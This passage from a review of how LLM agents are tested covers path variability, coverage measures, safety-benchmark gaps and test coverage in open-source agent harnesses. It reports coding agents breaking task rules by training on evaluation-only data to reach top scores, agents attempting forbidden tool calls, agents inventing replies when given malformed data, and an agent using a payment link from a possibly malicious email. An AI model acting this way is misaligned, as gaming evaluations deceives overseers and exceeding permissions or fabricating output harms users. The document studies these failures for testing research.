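Testers can't ignore the uncommon paths either. In Mehta's experiment, the models were right 82–87% of the time on questions where they followed one or two sequences, and 41–65% of the time where they followed four or more. Part of this gap exists because hard questions produce both more errors and more variety, but three of the four models still showed an association after Mehta controlled for difficulty. Models can also be consistently wrong. Claude made 61% of its errors on questions where it followed at most two sequences and its usual answer was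 wrong. A tester who knows the right answer can easily reproduce those errors.

A rare path matters if there are enough runs or if it does enough harm. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each combination of three agents and two models 52 times. Ten of the 312 runs (3%) broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on a file meant only for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. At that average rate, about 28% of teams that made ten attempts would have at least one such run, and a team that kept the best score would probably choose it. This usual way of exploiting variation between runs would therefore make rule-breaking much more common among the chosen runs than among all runs.

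Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about severity in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They propose twelve measures of reliability but leave safety out of the overall average, because an agent could behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. If a path has a 1% chance of occurring on each run, ten runs would miss it about nine times out of ten. Fournier and colleagues calculate that a tester needs roughly 300 runs on a single input to be 95% confident of seeing such a path at least once.

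### Whether different paths are equivalent

Two paths can differ in ways that don't matter. An agent that looks up a contact before checking the calendar may book the same meeting as one that checks the calendar first. Huo and colleagues note that one query can have several different but equally acceptable responses. If a tester could sort the 10²⁶ sequences into a few hundred groups whose members all behave alike, one test per group would be enough.

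Badertdinov and Golubev's findings suggest that agents often reach equally good results by different routes. They found 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness but different models and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. The agents in every pair differed measurably on at least two of six aspects of how they worked, such as how many actions they took or how often they ran tests. Two halves of a single agent's runs differed that much only 6.4% of the time. Agents with similar solve rates may have solved different tasks, but in selected cases large differences in method remained on tasks that both agents solved in all five runs.

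Yagubyan's data suggest that a tester might group runs by the sequence of tools the agent called and disregard the arguments, meaning the details the agent filled in for each call. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Differences in tool sequence were significantly related to correctness, but differences in arguments were not. Agents were right 90.2% of the time where their sequences were most alike and 61.2% where they were less alike.

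That rule would fail on the Django example. Both runs began by calling the same command-line tool to search for text. They differed only in one argument, the search location, and one succeeded while the other failed. Yagubyan's tools were simulated and fairly tolerant of differences in input. For instance, "Alice" and "alice" are equivalent in a lookup that ignores capitalization, but not in a case-sensitive one. Whether two paths are equivalent depends on the tools and the task, so a tester has to establish it for each agent.

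An auditor and a user could also reasonably sort the same runs into different groups. Someone who looked only at scores would rank the rule-breaking runs in the flight-delay experiment above the honest ones. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent is harder to audit for compliance when its sequence of actions varies, even if the results are good, although they accept that variety may be desirable in open-ended creative work.

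### Whether a test on one path informs about others

The objection most specific to language models is that they have no separately written branch for each path. A BDI programmer writes the train plan and the bus plan separately, so a test of the train plan gives no evidence about a typing error in the bus plan. In a language model, the same weights produce every step, and training has made them work in many situations that nobody listed. If a model handles a late train correctly, it may well handle a late bus correctly too, and the number of paths would then greatly exaggerate the number of tests needed.

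In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this, though without tools or a harness. They wrote 136 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture, in four versions that differ in details like names, order or layout but need the same skill. They gave each of the 544 prompts to 18 models six times. The five best models were right on 96–98% of single tries. Nobody programmed them for these prompts, so the objection is right that competence carries over from one case to another.

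The failures carried over much less. Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would get all four versions right four times in a row. The five best models averaged 85.8%. Small differences on a single try became large ones on this stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 97.8% to 91.2% on one try, but by 92.4% to 63.0% on the stricter measure. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on it, close to the 77.4% expected if failures on the four versions were unrelated. A failure on one version was therefore only weak evidence of trouble with the others. Among the 12 best models, in 61–85% of the tasks with any failure, the model failed on only one version and passed the other three on all six tries.

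A tester can therefore see 18 passes across three versions of a task and then a failure on the fourth. Some of these failures are systematic. On one spatial task, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. In total, 78 of the 108 tries at that version failed, compared with 11 of the 324 tries at the other three. A tester who saw only the results from those three would have had no warning.

These results probably overstate the problem. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model from an earlier panel had failed it, so the collection consists of prompts that models are prone to fail. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images, which many agents rarely need to do. On text-only tasks, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure.

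A model can also succeed at a task in one run and fail at the same task in another. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) had 12 models work through 73 aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit, three times each. In 30.6% of the 876 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. For ten of the 12 models, more than half the required steps that the model omitted in failed runs were steps it carried out in another run of the same task. A successful run in this benchmark showed that the model could perform the procedure, but did not guarantee that it would do so next time.

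The evidence supports a weaker form of the objection. Models usually behave similarly in similar situations, so a tester does not need one test per path. But the tester cannot see in advance where the exceptions lie, whereas a faulty BDI plan is at least a named entry in the plan library.

### The harness, the model and the two together

The path-count argument applies to the harness almost unchanged. Suppose a harness makes up to four attempts at each tool call. Each call then has five paths: success on one of the four attempts, or four failures. If the run continues either way, 20 calls have 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, combinations of paths. As with BDI agents, far fewer tests are enough to take every branch. Whether they are enough to find the faults depends on what state the harness keeps between calls. If each call starts afresh, five tests cover the retry code thoroughly. If an earlier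 failure leaves state behind, like the go-home agent's unfinished ticket record, a fault may appear only after a particular history. The tester can at least produce that history by replacing the model with a script that requests chosen tool calls.

The numerical part of the argument does not apply to agents built on language models. The model's paths are neither equally likely nor independent of one another, so a count of possible sequences cannot determine how many tests are enough. Bhardwaj and others have proposed coverage measures based on tools and observed paths instead. Winikoff and Cranefield's reason for wanting to cover all paths still applies, because the same error message can lead to a different next step if the text around it changes. A tester who has seen the model respond well to an error early in a run therefore has only limited evidence about how it will respond to the same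 error later.

An agent's complete execution paths depend on both the model and the harness. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.7 used a built-in editing command for 37% of its edits in a generic harness and 92.4% in Claude Code. Changing only GPT-5.5's reasoning effort, from medium to very high, raised its average from 24.2 to 43.4 actions per task. The effect of a new model can also depend on the harness. In the flight-delay experiment, switching to a larger model from the same family improved the results more than twice as much with one harness as with the other two. A team that replaces its agent's model can keep its harness tests and their coverage figures, but its earlier runs of the whole agent are evidence about a different system.

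## Experiments on whether more coverage finds more faults

Software teams measure coverage because they expect a test suite that exercises more of a program to find more of its faults. Researchers have often tested this on conventional programs and still disagree about how far it holds. In 2026 researchers proposed coverage measures for agents built on language models, but the main proposals come without evidence that suites with higher coverage find more faults.

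### Coverage and suite size in conventional programs

A suite that runs more code usually contains more tests, so it may find more faults simply because it is larger. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, designed an experiment to separate the two influences:

1. They took five open-source Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines, among them a compiler, a database and a charting library. Developers had written between 628 and 7,947 tests for each.
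2. A mutation tool produced between 9,552 and 50,302 mutants of each program.
3. From each program's tests they drew random suites of 3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on. They drew 1,000 suites of each size, which made 31,000 in all.
4. They measured the coverage of each suite and the share of mutants it detected.

The study compared the two measurements using Kendall's tau, which is calculated from every pair of suites. Tau is 1 if the suite with higher coverage always detects more mutants, 0 if it does so half the time, and −1 if it never does. A tau of 0.94 means that the suite with higher coverage detects more mutants in about 97% of pairs.

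They also scored detection in two ways. One score is the share of all mutants that a suite detects, and the other is the share of mutants in the code that the suite runs. Suppose suite A runs 50% of the code and detects 80% of the mutants there, while suite B runs 60% and detects 70%. If the mutants are spread evenly, B detects slightly more of them overall (42% against 40%), but A tests the code it reaches more thoroughly. With suites of all sizes pooled, the correlations with statement coverage were:

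| Program | Share of all mutants | Share of mutants in the code the suite runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

HSQLDB, the database, is an odd case because its full suite runs only 27% of the statements but detects 99.6% of the mutants. Nearly all of the mutants must therefore be in code that the suite runs.

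When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlations always fell. For Joda Time they dropped to essentially zero. For Apache POI, at the other extreme, the correlation between coverage and the share of all mutants detected stayed between 0.46 and 0.85. Across the five programs, coverage generally correlated moderately with the share of all mutants detected, but only weakly with the share detected among mutants in the code that a suite runs.

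Besides statement coverage, Inozemtseva and Holmes measured two stricter kinds, branch coverage and modified condition coverage. The latter takes eight tests for a single "if" with three conditions. The suites ranked almost identically on all three measures. A tester might therefore gain little by moving to a stricter criterion of this kind, although few of the random suites reached very high coverage, and some earlier studies found a benefit only at such levels. Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that coverage is useful for finding under-tested parts of a program, but that teams should not set a fixed percentage as a target.

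*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), presented at the same conference, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Because developers usually have one suite to judge rather than many for the same program, the study compared suites from a large number of open-source projects. Statement coverage predicted the share of mutants detected better than block, branch or path coverage did. Adding suite size to the statistical model did not improve the prediction. Inozemtseva and Holmes doubt that last result, because the model already included coverage, which is correlated with suite size, so size would have little to add.

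### Whether to control for suite size

Six years later, Gopinath and Holmes, who had been on opposite sides of this disagreement, re-examined it with other researchers. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that experimenters should not hold suite size fixed.

One of their reasons is that random suites of a fixed size are unlike the suites that developers and tools produce. A developer writes tests for a new feature or a reported fault and stops when she has covered it, rather than aiming for a set number such as 30. Many test-generation tools build each new test on the results of earlier ones, so their suites are not random either.

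They also object to treating suite size as a rival explanation to coverage. Suppose a developer adds a test for a function that no earlier test had called, and the test finds a fault there. The larger suite finds the fault because the new test extends its coverage to the faulty code. An analysis that holds size fixed therefore removes part of the effect of coverage that it is trying to measure. A correlation cannot distinguish this case from one in which extra tests find faults for some reason unrelated to coverage.

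Their third objection is mathematical. Some studies correlate a continuous quantity, such as mutation score, with a yes-or-no result, such as whether the suite detects one particular fault. That correlation cannot reach 1. If the continuous quantity follows a normal distribution, the maximum is:

```
r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2π × p × (1−p))
```

Here p is the share of suites that detect the fault, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The maximum is about 0.80 if half the suites detect the fault, 0.58 if 90% do, and 0.27 if 99% do. Of the 6,068 tests available for one fault in the Closure compiler, 23 detect it. A random suite containing a tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of the 23, so even a perfect relationship would give a correlation of at most 0.56, which is moderate by the usual rules of thumb.

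This third objection is damaging to a 2018 study by Papadakis and others, which correlated mutation score with the detection of individual real faults. It does not apply directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes's experiment, which used a different correlation and a detection score that can take many values. Only two arguments remain against that experiment, the one about realism and the one that test suite size affects fault detection through coverage.

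Chen, Gopinath and colleagues also built suites in a more realistic way for 231 real faults in Java programs. They added a test only if it raised coverage, repeated this 100 times per fault, then did the same with mutation score. Suites with higher coverage or a higher mutation score were more likely to detect the fault. Complete mutation suites detected more faults than complete coverage suites, but they were also much larger, so this comparison alone doesn't show whether aiming for coverage or mutation score finds more faults per test.

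The case for holding suite size fixed is stronger for LLM agents than for Java programs. A Java unit test costs almost nothing to run, whereas Bhardwaj puts a complex agent run on a leading model at $5 to $15. A team that can afford only 200 runs has a fixed suite size and needs to know which 200 to choose.

### Inserted faults in BDI programs, and neuron coverage

Mutation testing needs a list of the mistakes programmers are likely to make, and the lists for Java do not include mistakes in plans or goals. In 2013, Savarimuthu and Winikoff proposed the first such list for a BDI-style language, GOAL, guided partly by bugs in undergraduates' assignments. In 2014, Huang, Alexander and Clark proposed one for Jason and used it to find weaknesses in the tests of a small system.

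The go-home agent shows how a plan can be covered but poorly tested. A mutant could drop the rain condition from the agent's bicycle plan. A test suite that covers all three plans but runs only on dry days would miss this mutant, which can be detected only when it is raining and the agent has a bicycle.

One small Jason system is not enough to establish how often this happens. In *Towards a fault model for BDI agents*, Cunha, Cirilo and Lucena aim to describe more generally what can go wrong in BDI agents, but their short initial study mostly repeats Winikoff and Cranefield's path equations and leaves the catalogue of faults to later work.

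In 2017, Pei and colleagues proposed an analogue of code coverage for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. It was a popular target for test-generation tools until Harel-Canada and colleagues tested it in 2020. When they generated inputs to raise neuron coverage, the resulting test suites revealed fewer defects and contained inputs that were less natural. Most teams that build LLM agents cannot use the measure, because companies that sell access to a model rarely let customers see its internal activity.

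### Covering agents, tools and handovers

Many LLM applications divide work among several agents, which have their own instructions and tools and hand the conversation to one another. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, treat these agents and their connections as a graph that a test suite should cover. They extract from the program's code which agents exist, which tools each may and may not use, and which handovers are possible. Each item becomes an obligation that at least one test must meet.

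Their main example is a customer-service workflow for an airline, taken from OpenAI's published sample code. A triage agent receives each request and passes it to an agent that answers frequently asked questions (FAQs) or to one that changes seats. The workflow has 13 obligations:

| Kind | Obligations | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach each agent | Triage; FAQ; seat booking | Not reported separately |
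| Use each permitted tool | FAQ agent looks up an answer; seat-booking agent changes a seat | 2 of 2 |
| Probe each restricted tool | Triage agent tries either tool; FAQ agent tries to change a seat; seat-booking agent tries to look up an answer | 0 of 4 forbidden calls provoked |
| Make each handover | Triage to FAQ and back; triage to seat booking and back | 4 of 4 |

The four handovers involve all three agents, so the tests must have reached each agent too. That makes nine obligations met and four restrictions whose tests provoked no violation.

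For each obligation, a language model writes a test message from an imaginary customer that should trigger the required step, without naming the tool or agent. The harness sends the message to the workflow and records what happens. If the step does not occur, the model receives the record and tries again, with at most five attempts per obligation.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied this method to ten workflows with 403 obligations in total, using GPT-4.1 mini both to write the messages and to run the agents:

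| Kind | Obligations | Steps observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach each agent | 49 | Not reported |
| Use each permitted tool | 65 | 45 (69%) |
| Probe each restricted tool | 248 | 23 forbidden calls (9%) |
| Make each handover | 41 | 31 (76%) |

The paper's abstract instead gives 54 of 75 permitted tools (72%) and 36 of 48 handovers (75%). The table's figures are more likely to be right, because they match the sums over the ten workflows and, with the other two rows, add up to 403 obligations, whereas the abstract's figures would give 420. The paper does not explain the difference, which hardly affects the percentages.

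Tests usually succeeded when the target was one handover away from the starting agent. They missed more often when it was two handovers away or when two agents had similar jobs. In an investment analysis workflow, only 13 of 24 permitted tools were observed, compared with 32 of 41 (78%) across the other workflows. Many of the misses in the investment workflow were entries that looked like tools in the code but that the harness could not call. Some obligations may therefore be impossible to meet, like some pairs of action outcomes in a BDI agent.

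#### What a met obligation can hide

An obligation counts as met if the step occurs at least once in five attempts. In one workflow, a general assistant should hand users who prefer Spanish over to a Spanish-speaking assistant. In the first three attempts it answered the request itself, even when the user wrote that they were more comfortable in Spanish. It handed the user over on the fourth attempt, when the message asked for a reply in Spanish or a transfer to someone who could help in Spanish. The coverage report records this handover as exercised, but a tester reading the individual attempts would more likely conclude that it is unreliable.

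A step that occurs in only 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of occurring at least once in five independent attempts. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each evaluation once, so their results do not show how much the totals would vary between runs.

By the formal definition, a test meets the obligation for a restricted tool if there is explicit evidence that the restriction is working, such as a refusal. In the experiment, however, only an attempted forbidden call counts. Agents that always respect their restrictions would therefore score zero, and this part of the coverage figure can reach 100% only if the agents attempt every forbidden call. Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge this reversal and treat the count as a list of weaknesses to repair. That is a sensible use, but the count no longer measures how thoroughly a suite has tested the restrictions.

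The customer-service result of zero also leaves out a violation. One test was meant to make the seat-booking agent look up an FAQ answer, but the triage agent attempted the lookup instead, which the workflow forbids it to do. The results table lists this attempt as "off-target" because the test was aimed at another agent. Under the paper's own coverage formula, any test in the suite can meet any obligation, so the result should arguably be one of four. If similar attempts occurred in other workflows, the total of 23 is also too low.

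Each obligation concerns a single step, much like an edge in Winikoff's graph. A suite can meet all 13 without any conversation in which a customer changes a seat, returns to the triage agent and then asks about baggage. It can also meet them when the agents give wrong answers. Kahani and Bagherzadeh made the two airline tools return either an error message or malformed data. All four tests passed because the agents called the right tool, did not crash and did not show the customer the raw error, but the agents sometimes invented a plausible reply when the data was malformed.

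No one has yet tested whether suites that meet more of these obligations find more faults. Kahani and Bagherzadeh say their next step is to delete a permitted tool, remove a restriction or redirect a handover, and check whether a suite with full coverage detects the change.

### Five coverage measures for a single agent

Bhardwaj proposes a broader set of measures in AgentAssay, a framework for checking whether a new version of an agent is worse than the old one:

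- **Tool coverage** is the share of the agent's tools that the tests used at least once.
- **Path coverage** is the number of distinct paths observed, divided by an estimate of how many exist. A path here is the sequence of actions and tools, without the arguments.
- **State coverage** depends on the number n of distinct situations the agent reached, after grouping similar ones. It equals 1 − e^(−n/λ), where λ is the number of situations the tester expects for that type of agent.
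- **Boundary coverage** is the share of extreme argument values, such as an empty list or the longest permitted text, that the tests passed to a tool.
- **Model coverage** is the share of the language models the agent is supposed to support that the team has tested it with.

The overall figure is the geometric mean of the five, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Low nonzero values have a milder effect. For example, an agent tested with one of its four intended models, and perfect in every other respect, would score 76%.

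State coverage depends heavily on λ, a number that the tester supplies. If the tests reach 50 distinct situations, state coverage is 63% when λ is 50 and 39% when λ is 100. Bhardwaj recommends setting λ from initial test runs and acknowledges that this is circular.

#### Estimating the number of unseen paths

Path coverage has the same difficulty, since nobody knows how many paths an LLM agent has. If the agent's possible steps are laid out in an explicit graph, Bhardwaj suggests listing the graph's paths up to some maximum length. Otherwise he borrows the Chao1 formula from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species live in an area from a sample of individual animals. If a sample contains many species seen only once, there are probably many more that it missed. With d distinct paths observed, of which f₁ appeared exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the estimated total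 is:

```
d + f₁² / (2 × f₂)
```

Suppose a tester runs an agent 50 times and observes 30 distinct paths. Of these, 22 appeared once, five appeared twice, and the other three account for 18 runs. The estimated total number of paths is 30 + 22²/(2 × 5) = 78.4, so estimated path coverage is 30/78.4, or 38%.

One more run can change this figure noticeably. If run 51 takes a new path, the estimate rises to 83.9 and coverage falls to 37%. If it repeats a path seen once before, the estimate falls to 66.8 and coverage rises to 45%. Bhardwaj notes that coverage can temporarily fall as testing continues, which would be awkward for a team that blocks releases below a minimum percentage.

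The more serious problem is that Chao1 tends to underestimate the total. Let λᵢ now stand for the number of times path i would appear in an average sample of this size. To a good approximation, the expected numbers of paths seen zero times, once and twice are:

```
f₀ = Σ e^(−λᵢ)
f₁ = Σ λᵢ × e^(−λᵢ)
f₂ = Σ (λᵢ²/2) × e^(−λᵢ)
```

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives f₁² ≤ 2 × f₀ × f₂. The number of unseen paths, f₀, is therefore at least f₁²/(2 × f₂), the amount Chao1 adds to d. This amount equals f₀ only if all paths are equally likely. The more the paths differ in frequency, the further the estimate can fall below the true number.

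LLM agents probably have very unequal paths, with a few common ones and a long tail of rare ones. Consider an agent that behaves as follows:

| Paths | Share of runs |
| --- | --- |
| 1 common path | 22% |
| 27 occasional paths, 2% each | 54% |
| 10,000 rare paths, equally likely | 24% |

In 50 runs, this agent would on average produce about 30 distinct paths, 22 of them once and five twice, as in the example above. The tester would again estimate 78 paths and report 38% coverage. But the agent has 10,028 paths, and the tests have covered 0.3% of them. The sample would look the same if the agent had a million rare paths. The estimate is therefore best read as at least about 78 paths, and the coverage as at most about 38%.

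Bhardwaj relies on a proof that the estimate becomes accurate as the number of runs grows without limit, which is little comfort to someone who can afford 50. The formula also fails entirely if no path appears twice, because it then divides by zero. This could easily happen with coding agents that take 50 steps. A common correction replaces the added term with f₁ × (f₁ − 1)/(2 × (f₂ + 1)), but any 50 runs without a repeat would then give an estimate of 1,275 paths, whatever the agent. (Ecologists can also use these counts for a Good–Turing estimate, which concerns the chance that the next run is new and does not require knowing the total.)

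#### Whether the experiments test the claim about faults

Bhardwaj claims that a suite with higher coverage on all five measures can be expected to detect at least as many distinct faults, given "mild regularity conditions" on how the faults are distributed. To support this, he cites the survey by Zhu and colleagues and describes the link between code coverage and fault detection as well established, but he doesn't discuss the dispute over this link since 2014. He then points to his experiments as confirmation.

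The claim that coverage predicts fault detection in LLM agents is still a hypothesis, because the experiments Bhardwaj refers to do not test it. They consist of 5,250 runs with five models on shopping, customer-support and coding tasks. The published results give the length, cost and speed of the runs, but not the coverage of different test suites or the number of faults detected. Another experiment compares ways of noticing changes in an agent's behaviour, but it does not relate coverage to faults either, and every agent in it passed all its tests. Bhardwaj writes that experiments with deliberately inserted faults are in preparation.

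### Unsafe behaviour that safety benchmarks miss

A tester can also approach the question from the other end, by looking for failures that an existing set of tests does not anticipate. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, did this for three benchmarks that check whether agents use tools safely. Their method, SafeAudit, has four steps:

1. For each benchmark case, a language model writes a specific rule that would prevent the unsafe behaviour in it. The researchers reduce these to a short list that still makes every case in the benchmark safe.
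2. Another model invents new situations for the same tools. It first lists sequences of tool calls that could go wrong, then turns each into realistic requests. The main experiment has 500 new cases for each set of tools.
3. The researchers add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time, and after each addition they remove the cases in which the agent now behaves safely.
4. The uncovered rate is the share of the 500 cases that are still unsafe after the last rule.

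A benchmark "covers" a danger if the lessons drawn from it would prevent that danger elsewhere. For GPT-4o mini with the email tools of Agent-SafetyBench, 282 cases remained uncovered, a rate of 56.4%.

In one new case, a user asks the agent to reply to an invoice and use the payment link from the same email. The agent replies to the correct email but takes the link from a different, possibly malicious one. It carries out the right steps in the right order with one wrong argument, so tool coverage and path coverage would not distinguish this run from a correct one.

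The researchers tested three small models with four sets of tools from each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Lowest uncovered rate | Highest | Average of 12 results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11.0% | 69.6% | 46% |
| AgentHarm | 6.4% | 19.6% | 13% |
| ToolSafety | 5.6% | 78.0% | 35% |

Chen, Yan and colleagues summarise this as more than 20% of unsafe behaviour left uncovered. That fairly describes the average, but all 12 results for AgentHarm are below 20%, as are five of the other 24 results.

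The uncovered rate depends on the benchmark, the method used to write new cases, and the agent being tested. For GPT-4o mini with the health tools of Agent-SafetyBench, the rate is 69.6% with SafeAudit's cases, but 20.2% if a model writes unsafe situations without first listing the sequences of tool calls. On five sets of tools from Agent-SafetyBench, GPT-5 had uncovered rates between 6.6% and 13.4%, and Qwen3-32B between 27.8% and 46.4%. A better model applies the same rules to more situations, so its rate is lower on the same benchmark.

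The low rates are hard to interpret because the small language model that judges whether each run is safe is wrong 8.5% of the time. Step 3 could also push the rate down. An agent that varies between runs gets a new chance to behave safely each time the researchers add a rule, and one safe run is enough to remove a case. If an agent behaves unsafely in half of its runs and five rules have no effect on it, only about 3% of such cases would remain after all five. The high rates are more convincing. When GPT-4.1 judged the runs for four sets of tools, the rates were between 44% and 55%, compared with 38% to 63% from the smaller model.

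The audit gives good evidence that an agent can follow every lesson of a safety benchmark and still behave unsafely with the same tools. It does not test whether a benchmark with higher tool or path coverage would have left fewer gaps, because the researchers did not measure either kind of coverage.

### The missing experiment for LLM agents

An experiment like that of Inozemtseva and Holmes would settle much of this. Researchers would insert faults into the agent and count how many are detected by each of several test suites with the same number of runs but different coverage. Bhardwaj describes suitable faults, such as removing an instruction from the prompt, taking away a tool, truncating the context or replacing the model.

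An LLM agent's results vary even without a fault, so a test suite has detected a fault only if the pass rate changes by more than chance would explain. By Bhardwaj's formula, it takes 215 runs of each version to reliably distinguish an agent that passes 90% of the time from one that passes 80% (with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the change). Comparing twenty faulty versions with the original on ten test scenarios would take about 45,000 runs. That would cost at least $225,000 at $5 a run, but only about $1,350 at the average price of the short tasks in Bhardwaj's own experiments. The experiment is affordable for simple agents, but may not be for the long-running ones whose paths are hardest to cover.

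A team can use coverage to find the tools, restrictions and handovers that its tests have never exercised. But until someone runs that experiment, the team has no measured basis for deciding that an agent with 80% coverage is ready for release and one with 60% is not.

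## What agent projects test, and what fails after release

For ten open-source agents, Xiong and colleagues measured how much of the code each project's own tests run. Kimi Code had the highest coverage, at 72% of its whole codebase, so a rule that tests must run 80% of a program's lines would block the release of all ten. In the code that handles the model's output, which they measured separately, the tests run an average of 44% of the lines and 41% of the branches.

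### Coverage in ten open-source agents

Each of the ten projects had at least 10,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, a recent release, and a test suite that the researchers could run. They include coding assistants, a browser-automation tool and systems that carry out research. To find the code that depends on the model's output, Xiong and colleagues built a program-analysis tool that works in three steps:

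1. It marks every statement that receives a reply from a language model.
2. It marks every statement that uses a value from a reply, or that runs only if such a value meets some condition.
3. It repeats step 2 with the newly marked statements, following values through variables and function calls, until there is nothing more to mark.

The tool leaves out code that would run the same way whatever the model replied, such as the lines that create a folder for the session. On average, the marked code makes up 22% of a project's lines and 32% of its branches. These are the results for that code:

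| Agent | Lines covered | Branches covered | Mutation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi Code | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| Roo Code | 68% | 62% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| OpenHands | 55% | 53% | 42% |
| Aider | 54% | 49% | 35% |
| SWE-agent | 45% | 44% | 24% |
| Browser Use | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| PR-Agent | 27% | 26% | 17% |
| GPT Researcher | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | 5% | 7% | 4% |
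| Average | 44% | 41% | 34% |

About 38% of the mutants survived because no test ran them. Another 26% survived even though a test ran them, usually because the test didn't check the result the mutant changed.

In 42 of the 45 possible pairs of projects, the project with higher branch coverage also has the higher mutation score. Part of this agreement is automatic, since a test can't detect a fault in code it never runs. The comparison is also between different programs, so it does not settle the dispute over whether a suite with more coverage finds more faults than another suite of the same size.

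The number of tests does not explain the spread. Aider and PR-Agent are both Python programs of about 20,000 lines with nearly 500 tests each, but Aider's tests cover twice as much of the model-dependent code. Xiong and colleagues compared the tests of Kimi Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with those of OpenClaw. Both projects replace the model with a stand-in during tests. Kimi Code's developers also wrote reusable helpers that produce correctly formed replies, play out whole exchanges of tool calls and results, and imitate outside servers. These helpers let a developer reach code deep inside the harness by changing a few details, while OpenClaw's developers mostly have to build each situation from scratch. The helpers are a plausible explanation for the spread, though the evidence comes from reading the tests of only two projects.

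### Which decisions the tests reach

Xiong and colleagues also took a random sample of 700 decision points in the model-dependent code. The tests exercised every outcome of 26% of them, some outcomes of 25%, and none at all of 50%. The share with every outcome tested varied with what the code does:

| Kind of decision | Every outcome tested |
| --- | --- |
| Policy guards, such as whether an action is allowed | 50% |
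| Handling of tool calls | 38% |
| Handling of tool results | 18% |
| Error recovery | 18% |
| Coordination of steps and agents | 14% |

(The policy guards come from a separate classification of the same 700 decisions, so they overlap with the other rows.)

Tool calls are easy to test because their format is fixed and the developer can list the allowed values. A policy guard is often a single function, which a test can replace with one that always returns yes or always returns no. Error recovery is harder to test because it depends on what has already happened in the run, which the test has to recreate first. Decisions about free text are also poorly covered (18%), since nobody can list everything a model might write.

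The figure for error recovery comes from only 51 decisions, but it is the most relevant to the path-count argument because failure handling accounts for nearly all the execution paths of a BDI agent. In these projects, failure-handling code is among the least tested, even by a criterion that requires each outcome to be tested only once.

### Finding bugs by testing uncovered code

Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, a program that looks for model-dependent code that no test reaches, has a language model write a test for it, and revises the test over several rounds. Other test generators work in much the same way, but HarnessTester adds instructions about what a realistic situation must contain. For example, a tool's result must match an earlier call. It also lets the model look up how the project defines the objects it needs.

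With two hours per project, HarnessTester raised average line coverage of the model-dependent code by 26 percentage points and branch coverage by 25, which would bring the averages to about 70% and 67%. But two hours is not much for a very large project like OpenClaw, where the new tests detected only 185 more of the 46,967 mutants.

To see whether such tests find real faults, the researchers collected 250 bugs that developers had fixed in the ten agents. They chose bugs in model-dependent code that none of the project's tests at the time could expose. They gave each test generator the function or class that the developers later changed, but not the fix or a description of the bug. They counted a bug as found if a generated test failed on the old version, passed on the fixed one, and inspection confirmed that it had failed for the right reason.

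| Test generator | Average rise in line coverage | Bugs found, of 250 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarnessTester | 26 points | 43 |
| HarnessTester without the added support | About 13 points | 15 |
| Best existing generators | About 14 points | 2 |

The last two rows are the most informative about coverage. The reduced version of HarnessTester raised coverage by about as much as the best existing generators but found 15 bugs, compared with their two. The comparison is rough because the coverage and bug experiments had different targets, but it suggests that a test's setting and what it checks matter at least as much as the lines of code it runs. Even the full version missed 207 of the 250 bugs when told which function to test, information that a developer looking for unknown bugs would not have.

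Xiong and colleagues ran HarnessTester on 100 functions from the current version of each codebase. It found 122 bugs, 88 of them new, and developers had confirmed 69 of the new ones by the time the paper appeared. One bug was in Browser Use, which removes passwords and other secrets before it saves the record of a run. The code that removed them did not check lists nested inside other lists. HarnessTester's test put a fake credential in a nested list and then found it in the saved file. Running the language model for all 122 bugs cost about $82, although people also had to inspect every failing test.

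Bug counts did not closely follow test coverage. HarnessTester found five bugs in Kimi Code, the best-covered project, and 16 in RD-Agent, the worst-covered. But it found 11 in Roo Code, which was well covered, and only seven in GPT Researcher, which had lower coverage than Roo Code.

Branch coverage leaves out most of what an agent can do, but it is still worth using because half of the sampled decisions have never run in any test. Tests that needed few resources found faults in this kind of code that developers confirmed, though the tests exercised only a tiny share of the agents' execution paths.

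### What the tests in agent repositories check

Larger surveys have examined what developers test but have not measured coverage. For *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled 759 test functions from 39 frameworks (reusable code for building agents) and 439 applications. Tests of tools and other supporting components, such as databases and text parsers, made up 30% of the tests in frameworks and 39% in applications. About 5% tested the language model, and about 1% tested prompts, the written instructions given to the model. In conventional machine-learning projects, the model takes up 24–30% of the testing effort.

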